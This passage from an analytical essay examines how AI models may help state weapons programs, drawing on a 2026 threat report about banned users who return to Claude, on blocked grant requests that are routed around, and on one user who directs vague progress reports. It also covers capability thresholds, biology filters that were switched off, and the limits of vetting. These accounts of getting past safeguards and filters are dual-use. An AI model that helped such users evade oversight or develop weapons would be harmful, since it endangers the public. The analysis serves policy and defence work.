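In this example, the robots raise the saving from 10% to 25%, even though they only double the speed of one kind of work. The saving could be larger if better laboratory data also led to fewer outdoor tests, or if robots made production more consistent.

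Current systems are much more limited. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical laboratories can automate only some kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software does not.

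States are better placed than terrorist groups to run such a laboratory, and they have more experiments to justify the cost. But in the imaginary program, doubling the robots' speed again would save only another nine months, because production, storage trials and outdoor tests would still take six years.

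## How state-linked scientists and weapons engineers have used AI

Surveys of civilian scientists and records of software releases give only indirect evidence of how AI would change a weapons program. Anthropic published more direct evidence on September 10, 2026, in a threat report on how people had misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Those people included scientists at state-linked institutions and engineers working on conventional weapons.

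Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared public evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. Other companies' reports had covered other subjects. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that spread propaganda. According to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the public learned about dangerous biology questions to ChatGPT from the Wall Street Journal, whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies.

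### The five biology cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. All of them had bypassed its limits on who may use Claude.

| Setting | Model | What Claude helped with | Anthropic's estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military research institute | Not named | Editing research documents, after a filter had blocked work on a grant application | None |
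| Credible research institution outside the United States | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Literature, study planning, data analysis and editing | Limited and mostly clerical |
| State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour | None |
| State-supported research program | Not named | A database and design software | None |
| National public research program | Not named | Computational research and quarterly progress reports | None |

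Anthropic noticed the military institute in May 2026, when a safety filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at the institute. Anthropic investigated and found dozens of other life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. It banned the accounts it found, but members of this group were soon using Claude again. Claude later helped edit documents about the research proposed in the grant application, and Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

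The researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher could use only these two, which were among the company's weakest. The project was at a very early stage, but the research group probably already had the samples it needed.

The grant application written with Opus 5 included the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if something went wrong. Anthropic's filter did not block it.

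In the last two cases, the researchers worked mostly on computers and described largely medical goals. One researcher told Claude to describe certain research materials vaguely in the progress reports. The filter hardly interfered with either project because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted-access programs, which check who the users are.

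### How much the scientists gained

Anthropic estimated uplift only for the researcher who used the two weak models, describing it as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Most scientists would not call study design clerical, but the estimate is plausible because Anthropic's tests had found that these models could not do expert-level biology. Anthropic based the estimate on its reading of the conversations and its knowledge of the models. Measuring uplift also requires knowing how well the researcher would have done without the models, using colleagues, journals and ordinary software, and Anthropic could not observe that.

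The grant application is the clearest example of AI saving an expert time. If a scientist would normally spend four weeks writing an application for a four-year project, writing it in an hour would shorten the whole effort by about 2%. The gain would be larger if the laboratory would otherwise have missed the deadline, or if its scientists used the time to apply for several more grants.

Claude may have done more than speed up that scientist's work, since it supplied the central hypothesis. This would be substitution if the scientist could not have thought of an equally good one. Anthropic does not report whether the hypothesis was good or whether the application won funding. Experts who tested Anthropic's models in 2026 often found plans that looked plausible but had serious flaws, so a complete application may still be unsound.

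AI could save a larger share of the time in the two computational projects, because less of the work takes place in a lab. Someone would still have to make the designed molecules and test them. Anthropic does not say whether either researcher reached that stage.

The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. The company did not say how many had that potential, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*, but "most" implies no more than about 17. A CNN story (McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*) overstated the finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning.

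Claude's help with dual-use projects ranged from organizing documents to giving some trained scientists what Anthropic calls "true research assistance and acceleration". But none of the five published cases shows Claude replacing a rare specialist. None involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases provide little evidence of how useful those models would be to the same scientists.

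The scientists broke Anthropic's rules to use Claude, and some came back after a ban. This is good evidence that experts find AI useful, but people also go to some trouble for tools that only save them a few hours of editing.

### The dispute over what the cases mean

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the findings before Anthropic published them. He called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to the New York Times (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Weber said Russia, China and North Korea were still developing biological weapons, and he wanted to deny their researchers access to such models.

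Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also saw the findings early. She told the newspaper that they supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, disagreed. He told Gounder that nobody could determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. All the pathogens involved already cause disease in some parts of the world, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. The US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons program, Koblentz would want to know:

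- what the researcher had published and was interested in;
- which organizations the institution was connected to;
- who paid for the work;
- whether other evidence showed that the country had an active weapons program.

Anthropic's position is closer to Koblentz's. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research at the military institute into a weapon, though he found the institute's involvement concerning. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic does not claim.

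The users tried to hide who they were, but legitimate researchers might have done the same. Koblentz said the concealment could indicate a secret program, or simply that scientists wanted the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder not to name them, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe. Any scientist in an excluded country has to break the rules to use Claude, whether they study vaccines or weapons. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, although a scientist might also want to protect unpublished work.

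A military affiliation raises suspicion that a scientist works on weapons, but it doesn't prove much. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a country's scientists in the relevant fields work for a weapons program, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to have a military affiliation. A scientist with such an affiliation would then have about a 9% chance of working for the program. That is high enough to justify an investigation but far too low to call the scientist a weapons developer.

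Weber may have had other reasons for his conclusion, since he spent years working on foreign weapons programs. But the evidence Anthropic published doesn't establish that conclusion, and Koblentz's reading is safer. Even the scientists might not have known what their work was for, just as most scientists at Biopreparat didn't.

The dispute matters a great deal for judging the threat but less for judging uplift. Civilian virologists at a state institute have similar training and equipment to those in a weapons program, and both groups write proposals and analyze data. If Claude speeds up this work for one group, it can probably speed it up for the other. None of the help Anthropic describes concerned scale-up, stabilization or reliability, so the cases cannot show whether Claude would help with those problems.

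### What weapons engineers did with AI

The conventional weapons cases are easier to interpret because the users' purposes were clearer. Anthropic describes six: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons, mostly by writing software for hardware they already understood. The other two concerned purchasing and intelligence.

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers and managed several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

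The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service.

The failed test shows that writing software quickly was not enough to produce a working rocket. But experienced rocket teams also have failed tests, and Anthropic does not report whether Claude's work caused this failure. The group could learn from the failure almost immediately, whereas a biological program may wait months for the result of a storage trial. The group also kept some of its gains after Anthropic banned its accounts, because it had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

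Volz and McPhillips both infer that the group belonged to the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement. The United States lists the Houthis as a terrorist organization, but they also govern much of northern Yemen and have an arsenal. If the inference is right, the case shows what AI can offer a non-state group that already has hardware, money and somewhere to test, but it is a poor guide to what a few people without those resources could do.

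One of the Russian cases also falls between a state program and a terrorist group. Anthropic believes a small team of specialized freelancers, not a state body, was using Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. The team said it had received government money, but Anthropic could not verify this. The work began in mid-May 2026. By the time Anthropic stopped it, the team had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The freelancers already had the skills to set up and test such a system, so Claude appears to have sped up their work rather than turned novices into engineers.

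AI also helped with documents. A user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defense manufacturer sought approval for a naval weapons system and used Claude to help write a specification and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft, the user told Claude to criticize the proposal as a hostile expert would, then revised it. Anthropic concludes that this shortened the work on certification and compliance documents and sped up the review that people would normally have done. This kind of help is of no use to a terrorist group, which doesn't need a procurement office's approval.

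Another Chinese user, a defense researcher with links to military research institutions, built about 16 software modules for planning attacks on air defenses. The software went through 12 versions, and halfway through them the researcher changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic cannot tell whether the plans would work in a war.

In the purchasing case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for suppliers, write to them and prepare tender documents. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and at least some were for Russian government or defense customers. Anthropic says Claude and other software fully automated work a procurement clerk would otherwise have done by hand. An AI model could also have helped Iraq's biological program look for the large equipment it had trouble buying, though the program would still have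 needed a willing seller.

In the remaining Chinese case, a defense intelligence writer who led a team of three used Claude to study foreign weapons and the companies that supplied their parts, and to draft briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report. Here, too, AI did work that a government could have given to more staff.

These cases suggest that experts can get a lot out of AI. Some of the benefits would carry over to a chemical or biological program, which also has to write proposals, buy equipment and study foreign research. But software is a much larger part of a guided rocket or a drone swarm than of most chemical or biological weapons, so AI could replace a smaller share of a chemical or biological program's staff. The Yemen-based group still had to fire its rocket to find out whether it worked.

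### What one company can see

A company can observe AI use only on its own platform, and it may miss some of that. A government that runs a model on its own computers leaves no record with Anthropic. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defenses used a model on an internal network alongside Claude, so the Claude conversations Anthropic could study show only part of the project's AI use.

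Careful users are also harder to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 careless users and 100 careful ones, and detects half of the careless users but only a tenth of the careful ones. It will catch 50 careless users and 10 careful ones, so five-sixths of its cases will involve careless users. A well-run secret program would probably be careful, and therefore less likely to appear in a threat report.

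Anthropic's location rules also affect which cases it finds. It banned the researchers in both computational biology cases for using Claude from places where it does not offer the service. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule and might never have attracted attention.

Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases for publication and says they are not typical misuse. The published cases are therefore likely to be more alarming than the average case the company catches, though the most sophisticated users may have escaped notice. Nobody can calculate from five cases how often weapons programs use AI.

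The cases also don't show whether states use AI for biological weapons more than terrorists do. The 30-day search covered only activity associated with state institutions, so it could not have found a lone novice. Novices do ask about these subjects. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone used the guides to make a weapon, and Anthropic's cases don't show what happened in the scientists' laboratories.

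In a survey published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, 70% of over a hundred national security specialists said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two or three years. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that they considered the main danger to be that AI makes such work easier for less-skilled actors and states. The published cases can neither confirm nor refute these views. All five of Anthropic's biology cases involved trained scientists, but a company that wanted to illustrate misuse by novices might have chosen very different cases.

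Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care about its public image. The company was planning to sell shares on the stock market that fall, and one of its researchers had announced that he was resigning over safety two days before it published its findings, as the Florida radio station WDBO reported. Publishing the cases could make Anthropic look responsible and its models look powerful, but it also revealed that some safeguards had failed. These interests are no reason to think Anthropic invented anything, but outsiders cannot check its account without the conversations or the names.

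Other companies may have seen similar activity without disclosing it. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. Gounder notes that no US law required it to publish them. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the people who had asked ChatGPT about weapons and poisons but, according to The Decoder, did not report any of the incidents to the authorities and was not legally required to.

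## How AI companies draw separate thresholds for novices and experts

AI companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose about misuse and when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Most use capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would lead the company to add safeguards to a model. For chemical and biological weapons, the leading companies have usually written one threshold for novices and another for experts.

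### Known weapons for novices, new weapons for experts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, sets separate thresholds for novices and experts. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing new weapons. To meet this second threshold, the model must enable a well-resourced team to do all the work, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

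Footnotes explain what the terms mean:

- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities.
- The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023.
- The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

The team in the first footnote is much closer to a typical state program, which has fewer than a hundred staff, than to the Soviet one. Aum Shinrikyo, with its graduates and tens of millions of dollars, would nearly fit the description too. CB-2 is therefore a threshold for capable teams, whether or not they work for a state.

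OpenAI draws a similar line in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

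Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had one biological threshold for amateurs and known threats and another for experts and new threats. The company later dropped this division, and the September 2025 version has a single threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That threshold applies to actors with low to medium resources, so it doesn't cover well-funded state programs.

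The thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI combine two distinctions, between novices and experts and between known and new weapons. This leaves a gap.

| Who gets the help | Known weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | CB-1, High | No separate threshold |
| Experts | No threshold, unless the model needs no human at all (Critical) | CB-2, Critical |

Much of the work done in past state programs falls in the gap between Anthropic's two thresholds. Iraq's chemists tried to make known weapons last longer in storage, and the American program spent years trying to make its weapons reliable enough for the armed forces. A model that solved those problems for a trained team might not reach either threshold.

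The required scale of harm also excludes assassination weapons, which have interested most state programs since the Second World War but could not cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Although CB-2 nominally covers chemical weapons, they probably could not cause one either, because chemicals do not spread from person to person. A policy on catastrophic risk can reasonably leave out assassinations, but a finding that a model is below CB-2 is then little evidence about whether it could help with most of what states have wanted from these programs.

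### How the expert threshold changed

Anthropic has covered help to trained teams since March 2025, but it has changed the test twice.

| In force from | Who gets the help | What help counts | How destructive the weapon must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift, including much faster progress on existing work | No level given |
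| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The first version, which also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was the only one to name state programs. A model could reach it either by designing a new weapon or by substantially accelerating existing processes, so for about eleven months Anthropic's policy covered experts working on known weapons.

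Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the reference to states and limited the threshold to extremely destructive weapons. The May revision loosened the threshold by replacing "significantly help" with "functionally substitute", which raised the amount of help a model must give to meet it. The revision also tightened the threshold, which some critics overlook, by lowering the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to roughly the same scale.

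Under its new wording, CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace leading specialists, but a state program that already employs every specialist it needs mostly gains speed from AI. Suppose a model cuts such a program's schedule from six years to four and raises its chance of success from 50% to 65%. If the model did this by speeding up the staff's work and could not have replaced any leading specialist, it stays below CB-2. Another model might give a rich group with no such specialist a 5% chance of building a weapon it could never have built before. That model could cross the threshold even though it raises the chance of success by only a third as much.

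The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic promised to do if a model crossed the threshold. In 2025 the company expected the state-program threshold to require its next level of security, which was meant to stop even governments from stealing a model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It now recommends that the whole industry protect models against theft by well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

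Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped to build stronger defenses while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument is serious, especially for states, because they can use whichever good model is easiest to get. But it also means that Anthropic would no longer be obliged to make a model safe from a government after finding that the model had crossed CB-2.

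### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce new weapons or give novices enough help to develop them. The company called the risk low, with substantial uncertainty.

By June, Anthropic had changed its view of uplift, concluding that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It thought the model might even be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It still placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, because the model was weak at producing original ideas and at recovering from serious errors. The company described this judgement as much less clear than those on earlier models.

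The revised threshold had taken effect only two weeks before, and the older versions might have produced a different result. The June document states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February criterion that a model could significantly help such actors. The February version also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, so the result would have depended on which weapons the model could help with. Mythos 5 would probably have met the 2025 threshold, which had no such requirement and counted acceleration.

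There is some evidence that Anthropic was already applying a similar standard before it changed the wording in May, although the timing looks bad. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, the company's April assessment of Mythos Preview found that the model could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to substitute for expertise. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, lists the May change as a "clarification". The new wording may therefore have described the test Anthropic was using more accurately than the old wording did, but the change also removed a standard that outsiders could have used to dispute the June result.

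Anthropic published its next general risk report on August 14, covering its activities up to July 15. According to a news story on Webull, the company acted as if its models had crossed CB-1 but did not say that they could replace scarce experts. It again rated both risks as low and stressed its uncertainty about new weapons.

The August report also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said it had found no evidence of misuse, but a threshold offers no protection when the safeguards it triggers are switched off, and a careful adversary would look for such gaps. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps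 oversee the company could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

In September Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. It found that the model improved modestly on Mythos 5 but had much the same weaknesses: few new ideas, poor judgement, and mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch.

These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos 5.1 can replace a leading specialist, but they are weaker evidence that it cannot help a state, because an established program has people who can supply ideas and catch mistakes. In June, Anthropic also noted that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes substantial expertise in both science and AI, and a government can hire people with both. The weaknesses that keep these models below the threshold therefore matter least to well-resourced users such as states.

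### Is the new line too narrow?

Anthropic said it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". A stronger argument for the new wording is that almost any good research tool, including a search engine or a statistics package, gives an expert significant help. Every useful model would therefore cross a threshold set at significant help, whether it edits reports or makes a new kind of weapon possible. If a shortage of rare experts is what holds weapons teams back, it makes sense to ask whether a model can end that shortage.

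A shortage of rare expertise only partly explains the difficulties of the programs whose history is known. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but still spent years on production, testing and the effects of its own secrecy. Iraq lacked suppliers and time. A model that reduced failed attempts at production could matter more to such a program than one that replaced a famous specialist. CB-2 mentions testing and use, but it measures a model's help with them by whether the team would otherwise have needed a rare expert.

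Another criticism concerns the burden of proof. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that a gap in what can be measured biases the result towards "not crossed". Showing that a model can replace a leading specialist from beginning to end would require testing its designs in a laboratory, which would be reckless and probably illegal for a dangerous new weapon. Anthropic lists its inability to check the designs among the limitations of its assessment. A model could therefore cross the threshold without anyone being able to prove it.

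Anthropic handles the same problem differently for novices. It says it cannot be fully confident about whether its models cross the CB-1 threshold, and it treats them as if they do unless there is compelling evidence that they don't. Its 2025 policy applied this rule to thresholds in general, treating a model as having crossed one if the company could not show that it was far enough below. Had Anthropic applied that rule to CB-2 in June, when it thought Mythos 5 was near the threshold, it would probably have treated the threshold as crossed.

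Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new filters for advanced biology, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. As gentic.news notes, it introduced protections for both thresholds although it considered only one crossed. In version 3.4, Anthropic mainly promises to extend existing protections to more uses, so officially declaring the other threshold crossed might have changed the public product very little. The wording matters more for what governments and other companies conclude, because someone who reads only that a model is "below the expert threshold" could easily think it does not help experts.

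The article suggests adding intermediate warning levels, which could include one for models that substantially speed up a capable team, even if they replace nobody. Mythos 5 would have reached this level, and adding it would restore part of what the 2025 threshold covered. But the level would be hard to apply consistently, because nobody has measured how much sooner an expert team would finish a whole project with a model's help. Companies already have to judge whether a model can replace a specialist without having seen it do so, though, and judging how much time it saves is no harder in principle.

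The critics are right that CB-2 is a poor measure of how much AI helps states. It is a reasonable test for one danger, a sudden increase in the number of teams that can develop a new weapon, but using it as the only threshold for experts is a problem.

### Why measures built for novices fit states poorly

Anthropic's standard protections include filters that block dangerous conversations, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. These protections were built for the threat from novices, where the main danger is that a great many people might get unrestricted access. A safeguard that stops most of them therefore removes most of the risk.

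A state program needs to get past a company's safeguards only once. In June, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not think that states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was greater than with other companies' models. A government can also develop its own model, adapt one that anyone can download, or open accounts through a front company.

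Filters also struggle with experts, whose dangerous requests can look like ordinary science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers started by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines likewise have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. A weapons scientist might be able to divide a project entirely into questions that a medical researcher would also ask.

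Suppose 100,000 biologists and 20 weapons scientists ask a model the same kinds of question (the numbers are invented). A filter that stops half of these questions would obstruct about 50,000 biologists and 10 weapons scientists. Making the filter stricter or looser changes both figures together. A better filter can help only where the questions of people seeking weapons differ from those of biologists. Novices' questions differ more often, because novices are more likely to ask directly for a known weapon.

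Anthropic's policy also treats states differently than its public explanations do. The August article cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and warns that frontier models could accelerate them. CB-2 no longer counts acceleration, but the company evidently still worries about it, and its filters are broader than its threshold requires.

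### Vetted access and its costs

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a filter that passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Patients asking about test results and students revising for exams sometimes got the weaker model. An update in August reduced these transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

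The weaker model was Opus 4.8 at first. By August it was Opus 5, which wrote the one-hour grant application for a scientist at a state-associated laboratory. Experts sent to a less capable model get less help, but they still get some.

Anthropic vets professional biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved people and organizations access to Mythos and other models with looser biological safeguards. This vetting should work well against novices, who have no laboratory, publications or employer to show. It also lets a cancer researcher ask questions that a filter would block for the general public.

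Vetting works less well against a government, which can provide real credentials. A state institute may have a respected director, a long list of papers and a genuine vaccine project, and its scientists may not know what else their results are used for. A company could exclude whole countries or every institution with military links. That would make access harder for some weapons programs, but it would also shut out many civilian scientists, including some who study diseases that mostly affect their own countries. Some of them would then use another company's model or break the rules, as the virologists in Anthropic's threat report did.

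Even a fair vetting system takes up researchers' time. A large drug company has lawyers and compliance staff to fill in the forms, while a small university laboratory may have only the scientist who wanted to ask the question. Slow vetting could also delay defenses against the weapons it is meant to prevent, because the people who develop vaccines and tests need many of the capabilities that the filters restrict.

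One advantage of vetted access against states is that a company that knows who its advanced users are can notice when a supposed vaccine group starts asking about something else. Anthropic says in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that it shared intelligence from its misuse cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Vetted access does not help against a program that runs its own model, and it requires companies to keep and examine records of scientists' unpublished work, which many scientists will dislike.

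### Deterrence and resilience

If companies cannot keep AI from a determined state, governments can still try to make using a weapon less attractive. RAND found that state programs are hard to block but easier to deter than ideological groups, which points towards this approach.

Deterrence depends on finding out who was responsible for an attack, which is difficult when an outbreak could be natural. Assassins choose their weapons partly because the death may look like an illness. Inspections, intelligence and laboratories that can trace the origin of a disease make deterrence more credible. They cost money and need international cooperation, but put few restrictions on ordinary biologists. Deterrence does not prevent laboratory accidents, which AI could make more common if it led more governments to start weapons programs.

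Resilience means limiting the harm after an attack, through early detection, protective equipment, and the ability to produce vaccines and treatments quickly. It helps whether the attacker is a novice, a terrorist group or a state, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the purpose of a scientist's question. It also helps against natural epidemics. It works better against contagious biological weapons than against chemical weapons, which can kill within minutes, and it offers little protection to the target of an assassination.

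Biological defense is also expensive, as American spending on it after 2001 showed. Spending on general public health is easier to justify because it is useful even if no attack comes. Some defensive research also creates the problem the filters were meant to solve, because scientists preparing for a new weapon may have to study how someone could make it. A foreign government watching that work could mistake it for a weapons program.
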